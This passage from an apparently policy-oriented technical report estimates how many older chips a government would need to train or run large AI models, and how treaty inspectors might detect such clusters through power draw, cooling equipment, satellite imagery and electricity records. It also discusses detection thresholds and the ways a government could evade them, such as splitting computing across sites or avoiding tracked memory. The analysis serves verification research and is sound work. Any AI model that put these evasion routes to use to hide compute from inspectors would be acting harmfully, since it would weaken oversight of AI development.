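Google also simulated much larger clusters, including two close in size to the 167,000 H100s or 1.3 million V100s needed for a 100-day run the size of Grok 4's. The next table shows the share of each cluster's time spent on useful training.

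| Response to a failure | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| All chips stop | 72% | 27% |
| Training resumes without the affected chips | 88% | 58% |
| 16 groups train separately, and only one stops | 99% | 93% |

With the simplest method, eight times as many chips with the same total peak speed would do less than 40% as much useful work. Dividing them into 16 groups almost eliminates the difference. These results come from simulations, and Google's physical tests used only thousands of chips, so nobody has shown that the best method works on a million.

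In the worked example, failures and idle time in the pipeline would together make the V100s take roughly 20% longer than the H100s if both clusters used interleaving and restarted quickly. With a simple pipeline and ten-minute restarts, the V100s would take about three times as long. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days would therefore need somewhere between 32,000 and 80,000 V100s, instead of 26,500. A government would have a strong reason to improve its software before making more chips.

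### What real clusters have achieved

The best measurement on older chips comes from Nvidia. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) reports training a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100s, with eight chips sharing each layer. The cluster sustained 15.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a scaling efficiency of 76% relative to a single V100 training a smaller model. (The main text gives 74%, but the published speeds work out at 76%.) That single chip reached 30% of its peak, so most of the gap between advertised and delivered speed arose inside each chip, and dividing the work lost only about a quarter of the remaining speed.

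However, the speed in that result appears to include repeated work. To save memory, the chips discarded intermediate results and recalculated them later. The time taken for each pass through the training text implies a useful speed of about 19 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 15% of peak, compared with 20% for GPT-3 and 18% for BaGuaLu. The 35% assumed here is therefore optimistic for V100s running 2019 and 2020 software.

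Better software has since made that figure more realistic. Narayanan and colleagues reached 44–52% of peak on clusters of up to 3,072 A100s, or 33–39% not counting repeated calculations. They also found that a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed, even with fast links between servers.

In their most relevant experiment, Narayanan and colleagues added chips while keeping the model and batch size the same. For a model the size of GPT-3, quadrupling the number of A100s from 384 to 1,536 reduced the speed per chip from 153 to 141 trillion FLOP/s, a scaling efficiency of 92%. The estimated training time fell from 84 days to 23. With another method, which used neither tensor nor pipeline parallelism, speed per chip fell from 144 to 44 trillion FLOP/s over the same range, and the last doubling in chips saved no time.

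Even on the larger A100 cluster, each copy of the model processed 96 sequences per step, compared with fewer than five in the V100 example. The result shows that developers can add chips with little loss of efficiency while each copy has many sequences to process, but it doesn't show what happens when each copy has too few.

### How large a run could V100s support?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated when data movement would start to seriously slow a three-month training run, which they defined as utilisation falling below 80% of what one chip can sustain alone. They built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a model among a given number of chips.

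| Chip | Largest efficient run, ordinary model | Largest efficient run, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| A100 | 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP |
| H100 | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP |

The A100 does better than the faster H100 because its network is faster relative to its arithmetic. A V100 server has about the same balance between network and arithmetic as an H100 server, yet its limit is about seven times lower for ordinary models. A network that keeps up with the arithmetic helps a slow chip, but doesn't fully compensate for needing more chips.

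Even the V100's data-movement limit of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP is three times the highest proposed treaty threshold (10<sup>27</sup> FLOP) and six times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. A three-month run of that size would take almost 9 million V100s, so a government would probably run out of chips or electricity before reaching the limit.

The estimate is theoretical and leans optimistic. It assumes that chips never fail and that the pipeline has almost no idle time. It also lets the developer split text into pieces smaller than a whole sequence, which a real transformer can do only with extra communication. The results are sensitive to batch size: if it grows at the faster rate that DeepSeek reported, the H100's limit rises from 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP. The estimate is good evidence that no hard barrier lies below the proposed thresholds, but it doesn't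 predict what a new cluster would achieve.

### Training with less communication

Developers can also train with much less data passing between groups of chips. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group has a full copy of the model and trains it on different text for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others. The groups then average their changes and apply the average as a single correction. Doing this every 30 steps instead of every step cuts the total traffic between groups by a factor of 30.

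A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in parts at different times, so the network doesn't have to handle it all at once. In both versions, every group still has to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo* removes that wait with a central program that combines updates from whichever groups are ready, as long as there are enough of them. Google reports that the resulting models perform about as well as conventionally trained ones.

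In the worked example, the developer could divide the 26,000 V100-class chips into 16 groups of about 1,600. If the groups exchanged updates every 30 steps, each group would need an average connection of about 50 Gbit/s, the network speed of a single V100 in Nvidia's servers. The chips inside each group would need fast links because they would still exchange gradients at every step and tensor data in every layer. DiLoCo reduces the need for one very large, fast network, but not the need for memory, chips or electricity.

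*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public demonstration of training over ordinary internet connections. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants supplied the computers in return for rewards and could join or leave freely, but each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits. This compression made each update more than 146 times smaller, or about 2 GB.

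The run used about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, close to the total for Gopher and half of MIRI's proposed limit for new models. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% in the same evaluation. The models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the network's effect on quality, but it makes a large loss unlikely.

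Progress at this scale has been quick. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the compression method, put Covenant-72B at roughly seven times the scale of the previous largest run, INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on up to 112 H100s. That comparison leaves out Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model whose first run used more than half as much computation as Covenant-72B but scored no better than guessing on MMLU. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a system for training models above 100 billion parameters on clusters with slow networks.

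V100-class chips would be poorly suited to such a run. By the 16-byte estimate, a 72-billion-parameter model would need the memory of 46 of them, and matching the peak speed of eight B200s would take 160. Each participant would therefore have to be a small data centre with fast internal links.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this kind of community training from large companies' efforts to link their own data centres, and a government's effort would be more like the companies'. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt training run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. A government might also prefer several smaller sites because they may be harder to find.

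### Huawei's answer, and its limits

Huawei already makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its chips are made on a 7nm process, which is more advanced than the mature nodes considered here, but the strategy is the same. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips, and its newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD links 8,192 chips. These systems, which Chinese companies call supernodes, connect chips directly across many servers, so more chips can split the work of a single model layer.

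Other Chinese companies are building at similar or larger scale. In July 2026, Sugon exhibited the Dawning 8000, described as China's first domestically produced AI cluster with 100,000 accelerator cards, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). The article doesn't give the cluster's training speed, but if each card were only as fast as a V100, the cluster would complete 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 27 days at 35% utilisation. A Lenovo manager told the newspaper that supernodes improve efficiency by more than 30% over traditional servers, but this is a vendor's claim with no published test to support it.

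Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that Huawei can't close the gap with Nvidia by making more chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei would still produce only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. By his calculation, even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

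The forecasts are uncertain. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 chips. TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for the company in 2023 and 2024, so it's unclear how many chips relied on Chinese factories. But McGuire's comparison probably overstates Huawei's performance, since it uses advertised speeds. He notes that the 910C has 80% of the H100's rated performance but, according to DeepSeek, only 60% of its performance in use. He also says that Huawei's chips are much less reliable, which would matter more as clusters grow.

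His argument about competition at the frontier is convincing, but a treaty threshold doesn't rise as Nvidia's chips improve. At 60% of an H100's speed, about 280,000 Ascend 910Cs could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days. That is fewer than the 400,000 chips in McGuire's middle estimate for 2025, when he puts Huawei's output at under 3% of Nvidia's. With 200,000 chips, the US government's estimate, the same run would take about 140 days.

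Reaching lower thresholds would take only a tiny share of that production. One CloudMatrix 384 could reach MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under five months. If each chip in an Atlas 950 SuperPoD did half the work of an H100, one SuperPoD could complete 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 80 days. McGuire calculates that Huawei could make at most about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027 and contrasts this with almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia systems. An inspector enforcing a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have to account for all 600 SuperPoDs.

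## Would the cluster's power and cooling give it away?

Inspectors who can't count chips as they leave the factory may still be able to find a cluster by the electricity it uses. Nearly every watt a chip draws turns into heat, so a building that houses a 10 MW cluster has to remove about 10 MW of heat for as long as the cluster runs. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data-centre industry, reports that most operators keep their machine rooms between 18 and 27°C because hot hardware wears out sooner and can catch fire.

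### From chips to megawatts

The estimates here again double each chip's rated power to account for the rest of the site, which gives 0.6 kilowatts per V100 and 1.4 kilowatts per H100.

That assumption may be slightly low. Nvidia's server with eight V100s drew up to 3.5 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for cataloguing AI data centres adds 14% for other computing equipment and then 20–40% for cooling and power losses. Applied to that server, these additions give 0.6–0.7 kilowatts per V100. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that 100,000 H100s would draw 70 MW and the whole site about 150 MW.

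These figures describe the capacity a site needs, and its average draw can be lower. GPT-3's training averaged only 0.36 kilowatts per V100.

The power needed for a training run is then

*site power = 2 × total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per watt × utilisation × seconds of training)*

The table applies this to 100-day runs at 35% utilisation. The 28nm row uses the earlier working estimate that an H100 design would need six times as much energy on that process.

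| Chip | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 design remade at 28nm | 2.8 MW | 28 MW | 2.8 GW |
| V100, 12nm | 1.6 MW | 16 MW | 1.6 GW |
| MN-Core, 12nm | 0.6 MW | 6.3 MW | 630 MW |
| H100, 5nm-class | 0.5 MW | 4.7 MW | 470 MW |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the power for any chip that runs it twice as fast. The 28nm figures could be half or double those shown, because the estimate of the energy penalty is so uncertain.

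### What the cooling looks like

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that cooling equipment is the main feature that separates a data centre from other buildings, and that it becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller. They compare three sizes of site with surveys of American commercial buildings.

| Site power | Typical cooling | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | On 43% of buildings |
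| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m² and 3% of smaller ones |

An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine that uses fans to blow heat away. At 1 MW, a data centre's chillers look like those on a hospital or hotel. Cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data centre can fit in a building of roughly 2,000 m², where a row of cooling towers would look out of place.

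By these categories, a V100 cluster performing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days would need conspicuous cooling. A 1.6 MW cluster for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would probably have ordinary chillers.

Analysts can also estimate a site's power use from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation close together, then counts the cooling units and measures their fans. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, Epoch AI estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. It expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

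The method can produce large errors when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, so its first estimate was 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Some large sites don't show the usual signs. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. If each chip accounted for only 500 watts of the site's power, 20,000 would draw 10 MW. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as newer hardware packs more power into the same space, but that trend might not apply to a cluster of older chips.

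### How good is the evidence for a 10 MW line?

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for finding undisguised data centres at 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW at about 1 kW per H100. Under this report's convention, 10 MW would run about 7,100 H100s.

That limit is based on a single analysis, a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025. Clymer reports that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

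Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails. A classifier that finds half of all small data centres would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so a detection limit of 4 MW would fit the results as well as one of 10 MW. A 100-day run on V100s would provide 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 4 MW and 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 10 MW.

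Inspectors would also need to know how often a classifier mistakes other buildings for data centres. In a country with 100,000 large buildings, a false-alarm rate of 1% would leave them with 1,000 wrongly flagged buildings to check.

Aircraft can photograph a suspected site from an angle, and the pictures can show details a few centimetres across. That helps identify equipment, but the pictures show only the outside of the building, and a government can refuse access to its airspace.

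Public catalogues show what analysts can find when developers make little effort to hide their sites. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that they hold about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% range: 30–78%). The remaining capacity isn't necessarily hard to find, because Epoch AI focuses on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States.

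However, its searches usually start with a tip. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the area, found a large patch of cleared land and matched the buildings to an Amazon site in Indiana. Inspectors looking for an undeclared cluster might have no such tip.

### Looking for the heat itself

Infrared satellites could look for the heat directly. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a working data centre may stand out because it stays within a narrow temperature range throughout the day. They think inspectors could have this method ready in less than a year. They also warn that satellites are unlikely to tell an AI data centre from any other kind.

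The size of site that a satellite can detect depends partly on the satellite's resolution. Each pixel in the thermal images from Landsat 8, an American government satellite, is about 100 metres across, according to Teague and colleagues. The heat from a 16 MW site, spread over one pixel, comes to 1,600 watts per square metre, more than the roughly 1,000 that the midday sun delivers on a clear day. A 1.6 MW site would add only 160 watts per square metre. The satellite would detect much less than either figure suggests, because cooling equipment carries most of the heat away in air and water vapour instead of warming the roof. Friedland (2025) has begun exploring the use of Landsat 8 data to measure data-centre temperatures.

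Commercial satellites can produce much sharper thermal images. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes one with a resolution of 3.5 metres, which the company SatVu released in January 2026. It shows heat from the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards of a bitcoin-mining site, and SatVu says such images can reveal operational activity. But the site is one of the largest of its kind in the United States, so the image is weak evidence that the method would work on a 1.6 MW cluster. The image also shows that a bitcoin mine can have the heat signature an inspector would expect from an AI cluster.

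*Data centers are so hot their 'heat island' effect is raising temperatures* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study that found warming up to six miles from data centres. This doesn't show that inspectors could use the warming to search a country for unknown sites, because measuring the effect of a known site is easier than tracing a warm area back to an unknown one.

Construction can be easier to detect than operation. Teague and colleagues concluded this about underwater data centres, where the sea disperses the heat. On land, Epoch AI uses free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites to see when developers clear a site and put up buildings. But if a government finished its data centre before inspectors began watching, the inspectors would have to rely on signs of its operation.

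### What electricity records add

Large power supplies are also visible from space. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as very large data centres. They propose that inspectors visit any site with unusually high power use, and argue that governments could share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

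Training clusters draw a high, steady load, while demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls over the day. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, paper mills, cold stores and bitcoin mines also run around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. These sites average 75 MW, almost five times what a V100 cluster would need to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Inspectors would therefore need other evidence to tell what a large electricity customer is doing. They would also need the utility's cooperation, and its records would not include power that a site generated for itself.

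Records are most useful alongside satellite images. If each method found half of the hidden sites, and whether one method missed a site did not affect the other's chance of finding it, the two together would find three-quarters.

Electricity records can also help inspectors estimate the most training a suspected site could have done. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about 4.1 GWh at the energy efficiency recorded for GPT-3, but only about 1.25 GWh at that recorded for LaMDA, which was trained on similar chips. A site with V100-class chips that had used 0.5 GWh would therefore be very unlikely to have completed such a run, while one that had used 5 GWh could have. Inspectors would need to know the type of chip, since newer or better-designed chips do more computation with the same electricity.

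### How many sites would inspectors have to check?

Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 335–1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000–30,000 above 0.1 MW. These are 70% confidence intervals, and the true numbers may be higher because company-owned and Chinese sites are hard to count. The research firm 451 Research now lists more than 13,000 data centres, according to Bobray Bordelon's Princeton library guide (2026).

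If an agreement had 100 inspection teams and each could visit one site a week, they could check 1,000 large data centres in ten weeks but would need nearly six years to check a list of 30,000. The count for a 1.6 MW threshold would fall between the counts for 0.1 and 10 MW. A search could also turn up other buildings with similar power use, which even the longer list would leave out.

### Which runs do older chips expose?

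In 100 days, a 10 MW site could complete about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with V100s, or 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> with H100s. If satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW, the smallest 100-day run they could detect would therefore be lower by a factor of 3.4 if the site used V100s. How much this helps inspectors depends on the treaty's limit.

At the highest proposed limit, 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the V100 cluster would need 1.6 GW, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. An H100 cluster would also be very large, needing 470 MW, but the older chips would give inspectors much more equipment to find. At 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, switching from H100s to V100s would raise the power from 4.7 to 16 MW, crossing the 10 MW line.

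More efficient chips or longer runs could reduce that advantage. A 12nm chip as efficient as MN-Core would need only 6.3 MW for the same run. Spreading a run over more time also lowers its power draw, because the total energy stays roughly the same. Over a year, V100s could complete 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with an average of 4.4 MW. At 10 MW, they could complete about 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a year, so an inspector should not assume that every run above 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be visible.

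For a 100-day run near 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, older chips make little difference to detection. They raise the power needed from about 0.5 to 1.6 MW, but Clymer's classifier missed sites both smaller and larger than that. Even a 28nm cluster, at 2.8 MW, would draw less power than the largest site the classifier missed.

All these estimates assume that nobody tries to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government did try, inspectors could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Clusters of that size could complete 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days. They would draw 14–140 MW if built with H100s and 47–475 MW if built with V100s. Older chips would therefore make a large project harder to hide, but the evidence doesn't show that satellites would certainly find it.

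Production records provide another check on hidden clusters, but mainly for leading chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect further work could reduce the number unaccounted for to around a million. Inspectors would have no such records for chips from an undeclared factory, so they would depend more on physical signs and on people who knew about the project.

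A government might also divide its computing among several sites. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that monitoring only large data centres would encourage this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) argues that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work against small clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* makes a stronger claim, that several methods together would make a secret distributed training operation highly unlikely to stay hidden. Inspectors would probably need evidence from such methods to locate a V100 cluster near 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, even if it were all at one site.

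## What can older chips do with a model that already exists?

A government that downloads a trained model doesn't need the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run. Developers have published the weights of models trained with several times that much computing, and a single server of older chips can run some of them. Generating text with such a model depends mainly on fast memory, and an older process affects memory much less than arithmetic.

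### Why memory limits the speed

A language model generates text one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads every weight the model uses, does one multiplication and one addition with it, and then reads the weights again for the next token. The arithmetic takes far less time than the reading, so the speed of a single stream of text has a simple limit:

*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token*

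For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula includes only the parameters active for a given token. The next table applies it to Llama 3 70B, a conventional model from Meta that uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token. The H100 and B200 limits come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

| Chip | Process | Bandwidth, TB/s | Limit with 16-bit weights, tokens/s | Limit with 4-bit weights, tokens/s |
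|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12nm | 0.9 | 6 | 26 |
| H100 | 5nm-class | 3.35 | 24 | 96 |
| DF1000 (claimed) | 14nm | 6.4 | 46 | 183 |
| B200 | 4nm | 8.0 | 57 | 229 |

These limits come from the bandwidth of one chip. Several chips can split each layer and combine their bandwidth, as they must when the model is too big for one chip's memory.

The V100 is 3.7 times slower than the H100 by this measure, but nearly eight times slower in 16-bit arithmetic. If its maker's claims are true, the 14nm DF1000 would be almost twice as fast as the H100 by the same measure. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 quadruples the limit on any of these chips. The V100 can benefit even though it has no 4-bit arithmetic, because it can expand each weight to 16 bits after reading it.

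Real systems don't reach the limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that an H100 generating a single stream from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters used 27% of its peak bandwidth, while Nvidia's much slower L4 used about 81%. According to the study, the H100 fell short because the server's main processor takes time to start each small program on the chip. A slower chip may therefore get closer to its limit, which would further narrow the gap between old and new hardware.

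Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip processes a prompt than when it generates text. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, so it uses each weight it reads for thousands of tokens. For the language model Qwen3, *FengHuang* (2025) finds that generating text takes roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as processing the prompt.

Serving many users at once, called batching, has a similar effect. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every user's next token. With 16-bit weights, a V100 becomes limited by arithmetic at about 140 simultaneous users and an H100 at about 295. Above about 295 users, arithmetic limits both chips, and the V100 drops to about an eighth of the H100's speed.

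### A current open model on eight V100s

DeepSeek publishes the weights of V4 Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with about 285 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. A compressed version, *DeepSeek V4 Flash W4A16 FP8*, takes up about 143 GB. Five 32 GB V100s have just enough memory to hold it, and a standard server with eight would have about 113 GB left for users' text and intermediate results.

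Each layer of V4 Flash has 256 experts and sends each token to six of them. Given the total and active parameter counts, about 6.5 billion active parameters must be in experts and another 6.5 billion in parts of the network that every token uses. DeepSeek stores each expert parameter in 4 bits and most of the others in 8, so the chips must read about 9.8 GB per token.

If each of the eight V100s holds a block of successive layers, the chips work one at a time and can generate at most 92 tokens per second. If all eight share every layer, the limit is about 740. At 27% of peak bandwidth, which is what the H100 reached, the speeds fall to about 25 and 200 tokens per second, both faster than a person can read.

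Batching helps a mixture-of-experts model less at first, because different users' tokens go to different experts, so the chips have to read more weights. The next table assumes that the model chooses experts at random and that eight V100s share every layer.

| Streams at once | Experts read per layer | Weights read per step | Limit per stream, tokens/s | Limit for all streams, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
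| 1 | 6 | 9.8 GB | 740 | 740 |
| 32 | 136 | 80 GB | 90 | 2,900 |
| 256 | 255 | 145 GB | 50 | 12,700 |

The server can produce only about four times as much text with 32 streams as with one, and 17 times as much with 256 if it has enough memory to hold every stream's text.

Larger open models need more chips, but still very few compared with training. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which at 4 bits each would fill at least 25 V100s. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, has 816 billion and would fill at least 13. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta says two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each can run it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, an unmonitored group of chips can have up to 1,280 GB of memory. That allows 40 V100s, enough to hold either model, although the treaty's separate limit on speed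 would allow 126.

Software would be a minor obstacle. E2E Networks' *NVIDIA A30 vs V100 for LLM Inference* found that only one of the four programs it discusses for serving language models, vLLM, still supported the V100, and it crashed when running DeepSeek models on small numbers of V100s. A government with its own chip design would have to write this software anyway, and inference requires far less of it than a training run on thousands of chips.

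### Groq's 14nm chip

The best evidence that chips made on an older process can serve large models quickly comes from Groq, an American company that introduced its inference chip in 2019. Groq's product brief (2024) lists a 14nm process, 188 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and a rated power of 215 watts. The chip has no external memory. It keeps weights in 230 MB of memory on the die, which it can read at up to 80 TB per second, about 24 times the H100's bandwidth.

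Because each chip has so little memory, running one model takes many chips. *Real-Time AI with Groq's LPU* cites a Groq engineer as saying that the company's demonstration of Llama 2 70B ran on 576 chips, with the weights stored in 8 bits. *Groq Inference Tokenomics* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives the same number for Mixtral, a smaller model that fits on a single H100. The Groq system also needed 144 ordinary processors.

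Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, measured Groq's speed on Llama 2 70B at 241 tokens per second, more than double that of other providers, according to an announcement by Groq (2024). Groq later went from 250 to 1,660 tokens per second on newer 70-billion-parameter Llama models, using the same chips, through speculative decoding. In this method, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, reading its weights only once. Groq quotes Artificial Analysis as measuring 1,665 tokens per second with no loss of quality.

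Groq's *Inside the LPU* says the same 14nm chips serve Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Groq doesn't give the number of chips, but at 8 bits per weight the model would fill at least 4,350 of them.

This approach is expensive for serving many users. Patel and Nishball estimated that Nvidia's systems produced about ten times as much text per dollar of parts when tuned for volume, though Groq's had the advantage when tuned for the fastest response to each user. A government that cares about cost would want more memory per chip. But it could make 576 Groq-sized dies from about 18 wafers, at the defect rate assumed earlier, and would need no HBM.

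That last point weakens any treaty that relies on tracking HBM. Scher and colleagues' limit on speed, set at the speed of 16 H100s, would still cover the Groq system, because 84 of its chips are enough to reach it. Those 84 chips could hold only 19 GB of weights, far too little for a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits.

### The DF1000's 500 tokens per second

ServerNews reports that the DF1000 generates up to 500 tokens per second with Llama 3 70B. The article doesn't give the number of chips, the number of users or the precision of the weights. The chip's claimed bandwidth is too low for one chip to reach that speed for one user with ordinary generation.

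| Precision of weights | One chip's limit, tokens/s | Chips needed for 500 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 46 | 11 |
| 8-bit | 91 | 6 |
| 4-bit | 183 | 3 |

Several chips sharing each layer could reach 500, as could one chip if its speculative decoding were as effective as Groq's. At 8 bits, the single chip would have to produce at least 5.5 tokens each time it read the weights. This is demanding but possible, since Groq's software achieved a 6.6-fold gain.

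The 500 tokens per second could also be the total for several users. That would be unremarkable, since running this model at that rate uses only 13% of the chip's claimed arithmetic speed.

Adding chips speeds up text generation for one user only up to a point, because the chips have to exchange results in every layer of the model. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the theoretical limits of text generation, calculates that systems with current high-bandwidth memory level off at around 750 tokens per second per user on a model with 405 billion parameters. In the same study, quadrupling the memory bandwidth only about triples the speed once delays between chips are included. A government with many slow chips could therefore more easily serve more users than give one user a faster answer.

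### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes about six operations per parameter per token, the same as the original training. Two run the text through the model, two carry the error back through the layers, and two calculate how to change each weight.

Adapter methods leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. In the most common one, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the change to a large matrix of weights is the product of two thin ones:

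*new weights = W + B × A*

If *W* is 8,192 by 8,192, it contains 67 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The chips don't have to calculate a change for each original weight, which cuts the arithmetic by about a third. Memory use falls by much more, because training normally stores about 16 bytes for every weight it changes.

| Method for a 70-billion-parameter model | Memory before intermediate results | 32 GB V100s |
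|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1,120 GB | 35 |
| Adapter, original weights in 16 bits | 145 GB | 5 |
| Adapter, original weights in 4 bits | 40 GB | 2 |

Training an adapter with one pass over 10 million tokens of a military unit's own reports or computer code would take about 2.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, or nine hours on two V100s at 35% utilisation. MediaTek advertises LoRA training on a phone processor, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

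Such a job needs about 36,000 times less compute than the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow for further training of existing models, a limit aimed at much more ambitious projects. That limit would be enough to train V4 Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, on another 1.3 trillion tokens, more than Covenant-72B's participants used to train their model from scratch. This would take only 265 V100s running for 100 days and drawing about 160 kilowatts. Full training of V4 Flash would need the memory of at least 142 V100s, so it would fit on that cluster.

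### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores them, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers use it to improve models at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. A computer can also check whether a model has found and exploited a software flaw.

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. At that rate, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would be enough for V4 Flash to generate and train on about 960 billion tokens, or 96 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

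The usual estimate of 265 V100s is too low for this kind of training, because generation uses the chips' arithmetic circuits poorly. If the chips reached 35% of their peak speed in training but only 5% in generation, the whole job would take 2.5 times as long, and finishing it in 100 days would require about 660 V100s. The estimate of 265 is still reasonable for fine-tuning on existing text.

How much a model would improve is harder to estimate than how many chips the training needs. The French company Mistral trained its trillion-parameter Large 4 for three more weeks before releasing the weights, and its scores in coding and cyber defence rose, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Extra training can evidently help, but without knowing how many chips Mistral used, we can't estimate from this example how much 10<sup>23</sup>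 FLOP would improve a model.

### Processors inside drones and vehicles

Recognising objects takes far less computing than running a large language model. If a network needs 10 billion operations per image and a camera takes 30 images a second, the processor needs to perform 0.3 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia's Jetson TX2, a 16nm module that draws up to about 15 watts, has a peak of 1.3 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

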